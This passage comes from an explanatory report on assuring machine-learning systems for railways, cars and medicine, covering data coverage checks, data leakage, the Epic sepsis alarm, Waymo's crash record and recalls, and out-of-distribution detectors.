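| Plotting the data in a few dimensions (principal component analysis) | Collision-avoidance tables, damage photographs | Shows clusters and imbalance, which an expert must interpret |
| Searching for missing combinations of conditions | Mostly practice sets | Finds the gaps, but suits only a few conditions and depends on the minimum count chosen |
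| Measuring the information in each picture (entropy) | Damage photographs | Coarse, since an unusual class may simply be harder |
| Comparing recordings by numerical summaries (embeddings) | Speech practice data | None of four kinds of summary captured meaning |
| Cleanlab, a ready-made data checker | Handwritten digits, damage photographs | Finds blurred pictures and duplicates, but many checks need a good model first |
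| Recording which parts of a network respond (neuron coverage) | Damage photographs | Shows how the model reacts, but needs access to its internals |
| Measuring how a network separates the classes | Handwritten digits, damage photographs | Gave a usable boundary between digits but none for damage |

The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, which tells a drone which way to turn to avoid another aircraft, is a special case because its designers had already written the right answers for all inputs in large tables. The network only has to reproduce these tables in compressed form. The data therefore cover every situation, and only the network's behaviour is in doubt. The consortium had expected complete and representative data to give an even plot, but the plot of these tables was strongly patterned and unbalanced. An uneven plot is therefore weak evidence that data are missing.

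Two methods gave conflicting results on the damage photographs. The developers had enlarged the set with altered copies of existing pictures, a common technique called augmentation. This made the plot denser, which the consortium took as a sign of better completeness, but the plot also covered a smaller area, which it took as a sign of worse representativeness. The network's responses, however, followed the same pattern as before, and the consortium concluded that the model had learned nothing from the copies.

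Counting the pictures was enough to find the worst gap in that set. It had 3,659 training pictures of dents but only 28 of lightning strikes, and only three test pictures of strikes. The target was 95% accuracy, but even if a model got all three test pictures right, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that it finds at least 37% of such strikes.

The final report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), calls the results encouraging and rejects few of the methods outright. It also identifies more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and finds that no tested method isolates even some of them. All of the methods remain "fuzzy" and need expert analysis, and each combination of task and data needs its own assessment. An assessor can therefore use these methods to find particular gaps, but not to certify that no gaps remain.

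### Why pictures have no obvious gaps

Coverage is hard to judge partly because it requires a way to measure how far apart two situations are. An engineer can say that a temperature of 25 °C lies between tests at 20 °C and 30 °C. But even two photographs of deer at dusk are far apart when compared pixel by pixel. The National Academies therefore consider coverage hard to define for cameras and similar sensors, especially when the pictures were collected for another purpose.

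A network can also misclassify a picture whose pixels almost match those of one it has learned. The National Academies show a picture of a school bus that AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, recognises correctly. After a change too small for people to notice, the network labels it an ostrich. Someone designed that change to fool the network, and ordinary camera noise would seldom have the same effect. Adelard adds that learned algorithms have shown defects far from the class boundaries, where testers would not think to look.

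Mathematical proof can sometimes replace the missing measure of distance. According to the MLEAP report, engineers using current techniques can mostly verify a network's behaviour only near particular inputs. They can sometimes verify it for all inputs if the network has few input variables, which makes the drone's turn advice a much better candidate for full verification than a train's camera.

### The case for more data, pre-trained models and simulation

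Developers' best answer to the scarcity of rare events in training data is to train on them more often than they occur naturally. A fleet can record far more than anyone could label, but software can search the recordings for the few useful scenes. Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, estimated that less than 1% of the driving data from its fleet is helpful (Tech Brew, 2026). Motional therefore built a system called Omnitag to find useful scenes automatically. Mobileye, which makes driving systems, also argues for training aimed at rare cases in *Diagnosing the long tail*.

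Experiments support both collecting more data and selecting which data to add. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), from Waymo, used about 500,000 hours of driving to train models that predict how other road users will move and plan the car's own path. Performance improved steadily, following a power law in the computing used. It also improved in closed-loop tests, where the model's actions change what happens next, so an early mistake can grow into a worse one. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding scenarios at random.

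A steady power law makes the benefit of more data predictable, but improvement is slow. If each doubling of the data cut errors by 10% (an invented figure), halving the errors would take about 96 times as much data. Adelard likewise expects diminishing returns as data sets get very large. A better average also doesn't show that rare cases have improved. Suppose a model makes errors in 2% of ordinary cases and 50% of rare ones, and rare cases make up 0.1% of the total. Halving the errors in ordinary cases cuts the overall error rate from 2.05% to 1.05% even if the rare cases don't improve at all. Zheng and colleagues' result is more relevant here than the overall trend, because the extra data went where data was scarce.

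Searching the recordings cannot find situations the fleet never encountered. At an average of 20 miles per hour, 500,000 hours of driving covers 10 million miles. In Koopman's scenario, which has 100,000 kinds of surprise, that much driving would include about ten of them.

Pre-trained models could help with this problem. Their developers first train them on vast collections of pictures and text, and a railway can then adapt one with its own pictures. A railway may have no picture of an escaped ostrich on the line, but the internet pictures used to train the model very probably include ostriches. These examples also did not come from the railway's list, so they may fill gaps that no engineer thought of, which other remedies can do only by luck.

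That independence from the list also makes the benefit hard to demonstrate. Adelard warns that the origin of pre-trained models' data and code is often unknown, so the models may contain accidental or deliberate flaws that appear only in particular circumstances. The railway can't tell whether the training data included many ostriches at dusk, seen from a train, or only ostriches in zoos. If it tests the model on public pictures, it can't rule out that the model was already trained on them, which would invalidate the result. Adelard accepts that using pre-trained models may still be justified, particularly where the hazard is low, if the developers have enough information to show that the original data are relevant.

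Simulation makes rare events as common as the developers like. Aurora, a self-driving company, was running more than 735,000 virtual tests a day in 2019 and considered a virtual mile potentially far more useful than a mile on the road. There is a sound statistical reason for this. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a car following another that might brake abruptly. Random tests would spend nearly all their time on harmless situations. If the car in front brakes that hard in 1 of 100,000 situations, engineers can simulate only those. If 20 of 1,000 simulated runs end in a collision, the collision rate is

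$$\frac{20}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{100{,}000}=2\times10^{-7}$$

Random testing would take, on average, five million runs to produce one collision. The calculation is valid only if abrupt braking is the only danger, the simulated car brakes and steers like a real one, and the 1 in 100,000 figure comes from real traffic.

Simulated traffic has become fairly realistic. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) fits one statistical model to recordings of human and automated driving on several continents, including rare and dangerous manoeuvres. Simulations based on this model produce crash rates per million miles that are consistent with accident statistics. This is evidence that a simulator can represent how vehicles move in rare situations. It is weaker evidence that a simulator can reproduce what a camera records, and a simulator can match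 the total number of crashes while getting the mix of causes wrong.

Adelard objects that even the most detailed simulator simplifies reality, and that nobody understands well how small differences in the data affect the trained model. A model trained only on simulated data would therefore be hard to justify, but simulated data can fill known gaps in real data. If all the ordinary scenes are real and all the dangerous ones are simulated, however, a network can learn the shortcut of recognising the simulator instead of the danger, much as the COVID-19 detectors learned to recognise the source of an X-ray. Developers can reduce this risk by simulating ordinary scenes as well and by keeping some real examples of each danger for testing.

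More data, a wider range of sources and better simulators clearly help with conditions that developers have listed. The evidence that they help with conditions developers have not listed is much weaker, and depends mostly on pre-trained models whose training data is unknown.

### What would settle it for one railway or road

Standards already ask for part of the answer. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* points out that ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise without any fault in the system, requires developers to determine how much rare cases add to the remaining risk, although they cannot anticipate all such cases. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) suggests an argument that safety-relevant situations are very likely to be either known or similar enough to known ones for the right answer to carry over. A developer could support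 that argument with two measurements, because

$$\text{hazard rate from new kinds}=\text{new kinds per hour}\times P(\text{dangerous response}\mid\text{new kind})$$

For the first, a railway would define the kinds of object in advance, have people outside the development team sort what its trains meet, and count how often a new kind appears. By the rule of three, 300,000 hours without a new kind would show with 95% confidence that new kinds appear less than once in 100,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 trains could collect those hours in under three weeks, but the railway should spread them over at least a year, because three weeks in June would not be a fair sample. A depot or a closed tunnel might pass such a test. An open road almost certainly would not, so developers of a system for open roads would have to show instead how quickly new kinds are becoming rarer.

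For the second, the developers could leave whole kinds of situation out of training and test the resulting model on them. If the tolerable hazard rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour and a new kind appears once in 100,000 hours, the system may respond dangerously to at most 1 new kind in 100. Showing that takes about 300 left-out kinds without a dangerous response. The test's weak point is its assumption that unknown kinds resemble the ones left out. Developers can check this after release by comparing the predicted rate of dangerous responses to new kinds with the actual rate. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, already requires them to track safety indicators and feed back what they learn in the field, according to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024).

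Behaviour between the covered points needs a separate check on new pictures drawn at random from use, with results reported for each condition. If 2% of obstacles appear in drizzle, a sample of 30,000 independent obstacles contains about 600 in drizzle. If the detector misses none of the 30,000, the test shows a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 overall but only below 1 in 200 in drizzle. A railway that needs the stricter figure in drizzle would have to collect 50 times as many obstacles in those conditions or keep its trains slow when it drizzles.

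## Do test results and past records hold in later use?

Developers who have covered every condition they can think of still have to show that a good test score will hold after release. The evidence is mixed. One widely used medical algorithm performed much worse at an outside hospital than its developer had reported. Waymo has kept its crash rate low while moving into new cities, but its cars have repeatedly failed in particular situations. In two of those situations, failures continued after Waymo installed a fix.

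### What shuffling the data hides

Suppose a railway has 10,000 pictures from a trial train, and a scratch on the lens appears in 2,000 of them. Staff put dummies on the track the week the lens was scratched, so nearly every picture with the scratch is labelled "obstacle". If the developers draw 2,000 test pictures at random, about 400 will show the scratch, and it will predict obstacles as well in the test data as in the training data. A model that relies on the scratch will get a high score, then miss people once somebody replaces the lens.

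Random selection makes the two parts alike, so comparing them cannot expose a flaw that both contain. The rise in error between training and use has two components:

$$E_{\text{use}}-E_{\text{train}}=(E_{\text{coll}}-E_{\text{train}})+(E_{\text{use}}-E_{\text{coll}})$$

Here $E_{\text{coll}}$ is the error on fresh pictures from the same collection, which a random test set estimates. If the model gets 1% of pictures wrong in training, 2% in the test and 15% on a new train, overfitting accounts for one percentage point of the 14-point rise, and the collection accounts for the other 13.

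Developers can learn more by choosing what to hold out.

| Examples held out of training | Flaw that the test can expose |
|---|---|
| Random pictures | Overfitting to single pictures |
| Every picture of certain patients or objects | Recognising individuals instead of the disease or hazard |
| Everything after a certain date | Dependence on old equipment, habits or surroundings |
| Everything from certain hospitals or railway lines | Dependence on features of one site |
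| New cases during live use | Late or missing inputs, and people's reactions to the output |

A test at another hospital still misses a flaw that all hospitals share, such as the chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a model gets information in development that it will not have in use, usually something about the test answers. One common cause is several records of the same person, as in the pneumonia detector whose developers split the X-rays without regard to patients. Suppose every patient has four X-rays and a fifth of all X-rays go into the test set. The chance that a test X-ray has at least one companion in the training data is

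$$1-0.2^3=99.2\%$$

If the model correctly classifies 98% of X-rays from patients in its training data and 85% of those from new patients, its test accuracy is 97.9%. At a new hospital every patient is new, so the error rate is 15% instead of 2.1%.

Leakage can even produce an excellent score from noise. *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, 2009) simulates 50 patients in two equal classes, with 5,000 random measurements for each patient. The measurements are unrelated to the class, so any valid test should give an error rate of about 50%. But if an analyst picks the 100 measurements that correlate best with the class across all 50 patients, and only then splits the patients into training and test groups, the measured error averages 3%.

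With 5,000 random measurements, a hundred or so will match the classes fairly well by chance. Because the analyst used the test patients in choosing these measurements, they match the test patients' classes too. Setting the test patients aside before choosing the measurements brings the measured error back to 50%. The mistake can't be detected from the finished model, so an assessor has to ask the developers which step came first.

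Leakage is a textbook error that is also common among researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reports of it from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers.

Timing can also make test results misleading. An algorithm that predicts an illness should use only what the hospital knew before anyone diagnosed it. This is hard to arrange with hospital records, because doctors order tests and drugs as soon as they suspect an illness, often hours before the official diagnosis.

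### A sepsis alarm at an outside hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients need antibiotics quickly. Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, supplies a model that repeatedly scores inpatients for their risk of sepsis. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model in its own documents. Many hospitals adopted it before anyone outside the company had published a large test of its performance.

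*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At a cut-off within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alarm in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, 7% of all cases.

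Epic had defined sepsis partly by billing codes, while Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria, so some of the gap between the two sets of figures may come from the different definitions rather than from the change of hospital.

In a later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that the same model's measured accuracy depended on when its predictions were made. With predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients well, with an AUC of about 0.87. The AUC fell to 0.62 when only predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis were counted. It was close to chance when the predictions were limited to those made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent skill therefore came from what doctors had already done. A test that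 included the later predictions would show excellent results at every hospital, even if the alarm gave doctors no new information.

The alarm rate also turned out to be unstable, even though nobody had changed the model. In a second 2021 paper, Wong and colleagues reported that when COVID-19 reached 24 American hospitals using the model, daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. In 2022 Epic released a revised version that relied less on doctors' orders for antibiotics and that hospitals were to train on their own patients before using it.

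The alarm may still be useful at other hospitals despite its poor AUC at one. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 598 emergency patients at an Ohio hospital to care with or without Epic's alert, which went to pharmacists as well as doctors. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group. The trial tested the alert together with the pharmacists' response, and the response may account for most of the improvement.

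### Cleared devices and missing trials

Very few medical algorithms have gone through a trial of that kind. Lunde (2026) searched a clinical trial registry and a database of medical papers for evidence on all 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025.

| Evidence linked to the device | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
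| Posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Assessment of outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

A prospective trial follows patients from the start of the study, so developers cannot have tuned the device to those patients' records. Most of the studies Lunde found were observational, with small, uniform groups of patients, and often left out vulnerable people. Lunde partly blames a clearance route in which a manufacturer shows that its device resembles one already on the market. A gap in the evidence for the older device can then carry over to the newer one.

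These figures measure missing evidence, so the other 1,354 devices could be helpful, useless or dangerous. A search of one registry and one database will also miss some studies, including a manufacturer's unpublished tests. And some devices, such as software that only sharpens a scan or measures a bone, can't reasonably be expected to have a trial of death rates. For these, checking accuracy at several outside hospitals may be enough.

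The case for outcome trials is stronger when an algorithm changes what doctors do, because an accurate algorithm can then fail to help patients and an inaccurate one can still help them. The health-cost algorithm predicted costs well but directed help to the wrong patients. The sepsis alarm predicted badly at Michigan, yet patients in Ohio got their antibiotics sooner with it.

### Waymo's crash record

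Waymo has the largest safety record of any learned system that works in public. By the end of March 2026, its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver. Waymo (2026) calculates that they were in 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury, and 82% fewer causing any reported injury, than human drivers would have been in the same areas. Both figures include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

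The comparison, as Waymo describes it, goes as follows.

1. Count the company's crashes from the reports that US law requires it to make. For serious injuries, check the police report.
2. Take police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties and divide by the miles people drove there, leaving out freeways.
3. Raise the human figure for injury crashes, because the government estimates that 32% of them never reach the police. Leave the figures for serious injuries and airbags as they are.
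4. Weight the human rate by district, so that it matches where Waymo's cars actually drive.
5. Compare the rates per million miles and calculate the margin of error from the number of crashes.

Both rates count vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. An average crash in police data involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes for human drivers but vehicles for Waymo would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is.

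The 94% reduction is based on few crashes: the published figures imply about three serious ones, where human drivers would have had about 50. The standard exact 95% interval for three events is 0.6 to 8.8, which gives a reduction of between about 82% and 99% if the human rate is right. The table applies the same calculation to newer data, which cover 271.3 million miles to the end of June.

| Type of crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
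|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

These intervals account for chance in the crash counts, but not for errors in the benchmark. The most obvious place for an error is step 3, because the 32% is a national estimate and reporting varies from place to place. Without any correction, the expected number of injury crashes would drop to about 696 and the reduction to 74%, so the conclusion would still hold. Waymo also acknowledges that the benchmark does not account for the time of day, and that its current cities get hardly any snow.

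Another objection is that the human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25 million miles driven by Waymo's cars with claims for recent models driven by people. Waymo's bodily injury claims were still 90% lower. Nobody has a good mileage figure for sober drivers, so Waymo can't yet be reliably compared with them.

Waymo's record is weaker evidence in places where it has driven less. In Atlanta its cars had covered 5.4 million miles by March without a serious crash, while human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. But a fleet with the human crash rate would have a 30% chance ($e^{-1.2}$) of having none. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on Waymo's rate is about two and a half times the human rate. Waymo therefore claims statistical significance in Atlanta only for airbag crashes (94% fewer)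 and injury crashes (86% fewer), which are more common. It has not driven enough miles anywhere to support conclusions about deaths alone.

Even so, these figures are good evidence that an average can hold in new places. Between two updates, Waymo merged its service areas around San Francisco and added airports, and its results in Atlanta became statistically significant, but the overall reduction barely changed. Carol Flannagan, a traffic-safety researcher whom Waymo quotes, considers this consistency across cities a reason to trust the conclusions.

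The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The average covers only surface streets because Waymo has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison.

### Cars that set off again beside a school bus

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a bus and then drove on too early. The company recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles that December.

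Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the road-safety regulator, NHTSA. The software had for some time included a rule that cars should avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next. Afterwards, a car waiting behind a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to clear the path. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. The company installed a correction between 5 and 17 November, after what it called successful validation.

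The filing shows why a long record is weak evidence about new software. The rule and the cars had both been in use for a great many miles, but the fault appeared only when the old rule was used with a new prediction method. The filing does not mention training data or show whether the new method was learned.

The crash statistics don't reflect the fault either. NHTSA lists 12 citations connected with it and no collisions, so it did not affect the 94% figure.

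In November 2026 the regulator opened a query into whether the correction had worked, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the company reported that the correction was complete. Schools in Austin documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, and schools in Atlanta documented six.

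A software fix for Waymo's cars may have worked even though most of the school bus incidents NHTSA counted came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, and the period since the fix is several times as long. If there were 20 incidents in those two months and then three a month for ten months, 60% of the incidents would have come after the fix, although the monthly rate fell by 70%. To judge the fix, investigators need to know how often the cars met a stopped school bus before and after it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the regulator's document marks even the total number of incidents as confidential.

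A lower rate might still not be enough. The law requires a driver to stay stopped every time, so if a few violations keep occurring, the remedy has not removed the defect. The later incidents may also have other causes, which the query is meant to establish. Bot Mutiny repeats Waymo's reply from press reports that it has greatly improved the cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March. This is somewhat encouraging, but those months include the summer holidays, and a violation can lead to a citation only if somebody notices it.

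### Closed freeway lanes

Problems on freeways also recurred after Waymo responded to them. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a construction zone. Waymo cars did the same five times on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving, changed its procedures and then resumed it. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working.

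Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles after these events. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company explains that the cars had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A failure of recognition could come from too few training pictures of cones at night or from many other causes, and Waymo does not blame the data or any other single part of the system. Its remedy included better recognition, new priorities, lower speeds in suspected construction zones, more remote assistance, and advance warning of planned closures. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

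On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It found "recurrent incursions" that earlier corrections had not stopped, and called them an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, out of the 13 where it operates (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

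Two more recalls followed within days, covering all 4,488 of the driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall. The company reported no collisions or injuries from this problem (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). The other recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. A car had followed an officer's directions, but something then blocked its view of the officer, and a collision resulted.

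A separate recall in the spring followed an incident on 20 April in which an unoccupied car encountered a flooded road (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*). Any engineer would include floods, cones and hand signals in a list of driving conditions, but listing them does not ensure that the cars respond correctly every time, which was the difficulty here.

The June recall describes 13 entries into construction zones, but they fall on only three days. Cars with identical software tend to make the same mistake at the same place until somebody intervenes, whereas a human driver may correctly read a row of cones that the previous driver misread. The 13 entries are therefore far from independent, like frames from one video.

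### Average risk and particular failures

Supporters of robotaxis say this record shows lives saved, with some traffic violations that hurt almost nobody, while critics see a company that keeps finding out in public that there are situations its cars cannot handle. The evidence fits both descriptions, and the two sides mostly disagree about which decision it should inform.

The average is the right figure for deciding whether Waymo's cars should be on city streets at all. The fleet had about 55 fewer serious crashes than the human benchmark, and the school-bus violations, which caused no collisions, are not nearly enough to offset that difference. Waymo estimates that its driving prevents one serious crash every eight days, so taking the cars off the streets would also lead to injuries.

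As with the wheelchair users at the level crossing, though, the average can hide a serious failure in a rare situation. Suppose one mile in 10,000 leads through circumstances in which the car has 100 times the average human rate of serious crashes. With a human rate of 0.21 per million miles, this adds

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times100\times0.21=0.0021$$

serious crashes per million miles, or about 0.6 over Waymo's whole record. The likeliest number of such crashes so far would be zero, and the headline reduction would still be about 95%. A parent at a school bus stop could reasonably want to know about those circumstances, and the average would not help.

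A past record helps even less when a company adds something new. Potter notes that Waymo has cited its 95% figure in earlier disputes, but that figure excludes freeways, so it has no direct bearing on California's restriction. Safe driving in town is some reason to expect safe driving on freeways, because the sensors and much of the software are the same. But higher speeds and lane closures are reasons for doubt, and the incidents in April, May and November have added to it.

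More miles of the same kind would narrow the interval around the average but wouldn't settle either argument. Outside researchers could provide better evidence on the average by repeating the calculation, since Waymo publishes its crash list and mileage. Benchmarks that account for time of day and whether drivers were sober would also help. Freeways need a separate benchmark. If human drivers had one serious crash per 10 million freeway miles (an invented figure), Waymo would have to drive 30 million freeway miles without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower.

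To assess a particular situation, investigators should count encounters instead of miles, and errors instead of crashes. If each of 3,000 cars met one stopped school bus a week, the fleet would have 30,000 encounters in ten school weeks. If there were no violations, and the encounters were varied enough to treat as independent, investigators could conclude that the violation rate was below 1 in 10,000. Closures are scarcer, so the limit would be looser. If the cars met 300 separate closures and entered none, the rate would be below 1 in 100 per closure, which may not satisfy the people who work inside them. Waymo could add staged closures and simulations of past ones, but it would have to repeat at least the simulations for every release, since the school-bus fault arrived with an update.

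California is asking for evidence of this second kind. Before it reopens the freeways, the department wants proof that the driverless system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has not said how many closures would be enough.

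## Can a system recognise inputs unlike its training data?

If an automated train could recognise images unlike its training data, it could slow down or hand over to a person, and gaps in that data would matter much less. Engineers who build a safe system around the algorithm would gain a general-purpose monitor. Those who specify its training data could leave out more situations, and those who measure failure rates could limit their claims to inputs like the ones they tested. Existing detectors work well on some unfamiliar inputs and badly on others, and developers can't know beforehand which kind a system will encounter.

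### Why a model can be confident about an ostrich

Suppose a railway trains a network to tell cows from fallen branches. The network computes a raw score $z$ for each class, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(\text{cow})=\frac{e^{z_{\text{cow}}}}{e^{z_{\text{cow}}}+e^{z_{\text{branch}}}}$$

A good picture of a cow might score 6 for "cow" and 1 for "branch", which gives "cow" a probability of 99.3%. A picture of an ostrich might score 1 and −4. Both scores are much lower, but the difference is still 5, so "cow" again gets a probability of 99.3%. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so the network cannot assign any probability to "neither".

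Training does not prevent a network from confidently misclassifying inputs unlike its training data, because the network needs to learn only the features that separate its own classes. For example, a model that distinguishes cats from dogs may confidently misclassify an aeroplane that shares one of those features (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*).

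Low confidence is just as ambiguous, because many ImageNet pictures fit several labels and a model should have low confidence in any one of them. When Li and colleagues compared such pictures with pictures of new classes, confidence barely distinguished the two groups (AUC of about 0.6).

Developers can also train a model to output a separate confidence value, or check whether its answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. Adelard's warning against using confidence values in reliability calculations applies to these methods too. The study advises against relying heavily on any monitor to catch errors on unfamiliar inputs. Developers should instead make the algorithm more robust, and use the hazard analysis to work out what happens when such an error gets through.

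### Four signals that a detector can use

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a University of York review from October 2025, covers dozens of detectors. Most use the model's output scores, distances between its internal features, an estimate of how common an input is, or disagreement among several models.

The simplest detector flags an input when its highest softmax probability is low. Others use the raw scores, which would help with the ostrich above. Li and colleagues tested detectors of this type on 14 models trained on ImageNet. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

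A distance detector takes the features that the network computes just before its answer and measures how far they lie from the average of the nearest class, usually in units of the spread in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance). This fails when the network has never learned the relevant feature. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The detector's AUC was 0.537, hardly better than guessing, because training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats.

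Density models learn how often each kind of input occurs and flag the rare ones, but even a perfect density model can mislead. In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve around 2, both with a spread of 1. The values −2 and 2 are equally rare among familiar inputs, so a density model treats them alike. But the ratio of the unfamiliar curve to the familiar one is $e^{2x-2}$, so 2 is about seven times as common among unfamiliar inputs as among familiar ones, while −2 is about 400 times less common.

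The last approach is to train several models and raise an alarm when their outputs differ. More training data tends to make the outputs more alike, and Li and colleagues point out that this can happen on unfamiliar inputs too. The York review considers these methods inadequate for most safety-critical uses in operation, though suitable for verification and for systems with a low safety integrity level.

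Flaws in the training data also weaken detectors. The review cites an experiment in which 20 detectors did worse overall after training on unreliable labels. Many could not distinguish unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones that the model had misclassified.

Li and colleagues conclude that detectors built on an ordinary classifier are fundamentally unsuited to the task. Their argument is a persuasive reason not to rely on these detectors, but it somewhat understates their usefulness. If a false alarm only makes a depot train pause, catching 40% of unfamiliar objects is better than catching none. Larger models also help. The review mentions one, pre-trained on pictures and text, that recognised closely related new classes with over 90% accuracy, although it needed the names of those classes. But even with features from the largest model Li and colleagues tried, a detector trained directly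 on the unfamiliar pictures fell more than 0.05 short of a perfect AUC on a difficult test set.

### Tuned on one data set, tested on another

Developers tune the settings of many detectors on examples of unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues added an "anything else" class to a network that recognised keyboards and porcupines, using pictures of cups and skyscrapers as training examples for that class. The network then put bottles and cans in the class, but not hamsters or mice.

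Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much this matters. Researchers usually tune a detector on part of an unfamiliar data set and test it on the rest. Lee and Kang also tested on data sets not used for tuning. Their familiar images came from ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes, and the smaller CIFAR-100. The unfamiliar images came from five collections for ImageNet-1k, including wildlife photographs and textures, and six for CIFAR-100, including handwritten digits and house numbers.

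| What developers fit to unfamiliar pictures | ImageNet, same collection | ImageNet, new collection | CIFAR-100, same collection | CIFAR-100, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| Weights for 13 summary measures | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Weights for all internal features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

The figures are AUCs. On CIFAR-100, the most heavily fitted detector scores very well in the usual test but does worse than an unfitted detector on a new collection. It had learned to recognise the original collection, much as the pneumonia model had learned to recognise the hospital.

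The size of the loss has a simple geometry. Let $\Delta$ be the arrow from the average familiar picture to the average picture in the new collection, measured in units of spread. If the arrow for the tuning collections points in a direction that differs by an angle $\theta$, a linear detector loses

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

of the separation between familiar and unfamiliar pictures. For features that reveal which familiar class a picture resembles, $\cos\theta$ averaged 0.42, so the detector loses 58% of the separation. For summaries that leave out that information it averaged 0.91, a loss of 9%. Tuning one constant on a separate validation collection, which is common practice, caused no loss on either benchmark.

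Developers who have no unfamiliar pictures often tune their detectors on random noise or deliberately altered images. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) notes that earlier work had left open how to generate these substitutes.

Bad picture quality makes detection harder still. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) reports results for seven common detectors on heavily degraded pictures, with a ResNet-50 network and an ImageNet-based benchmark. At the setting that accepts 95% of familiar pictures, the detectors caught only 15% to 23% of the unfamiliar ones. A detector that works well with one network may also work poorly with another. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 models and found that the pairing of model and detector accounted for over 20% of the variation in results. Some training methods improved a model's accuracy but made detection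 worse, so a railway that retrains its network should test the detector again.

### One real alarm in fifty

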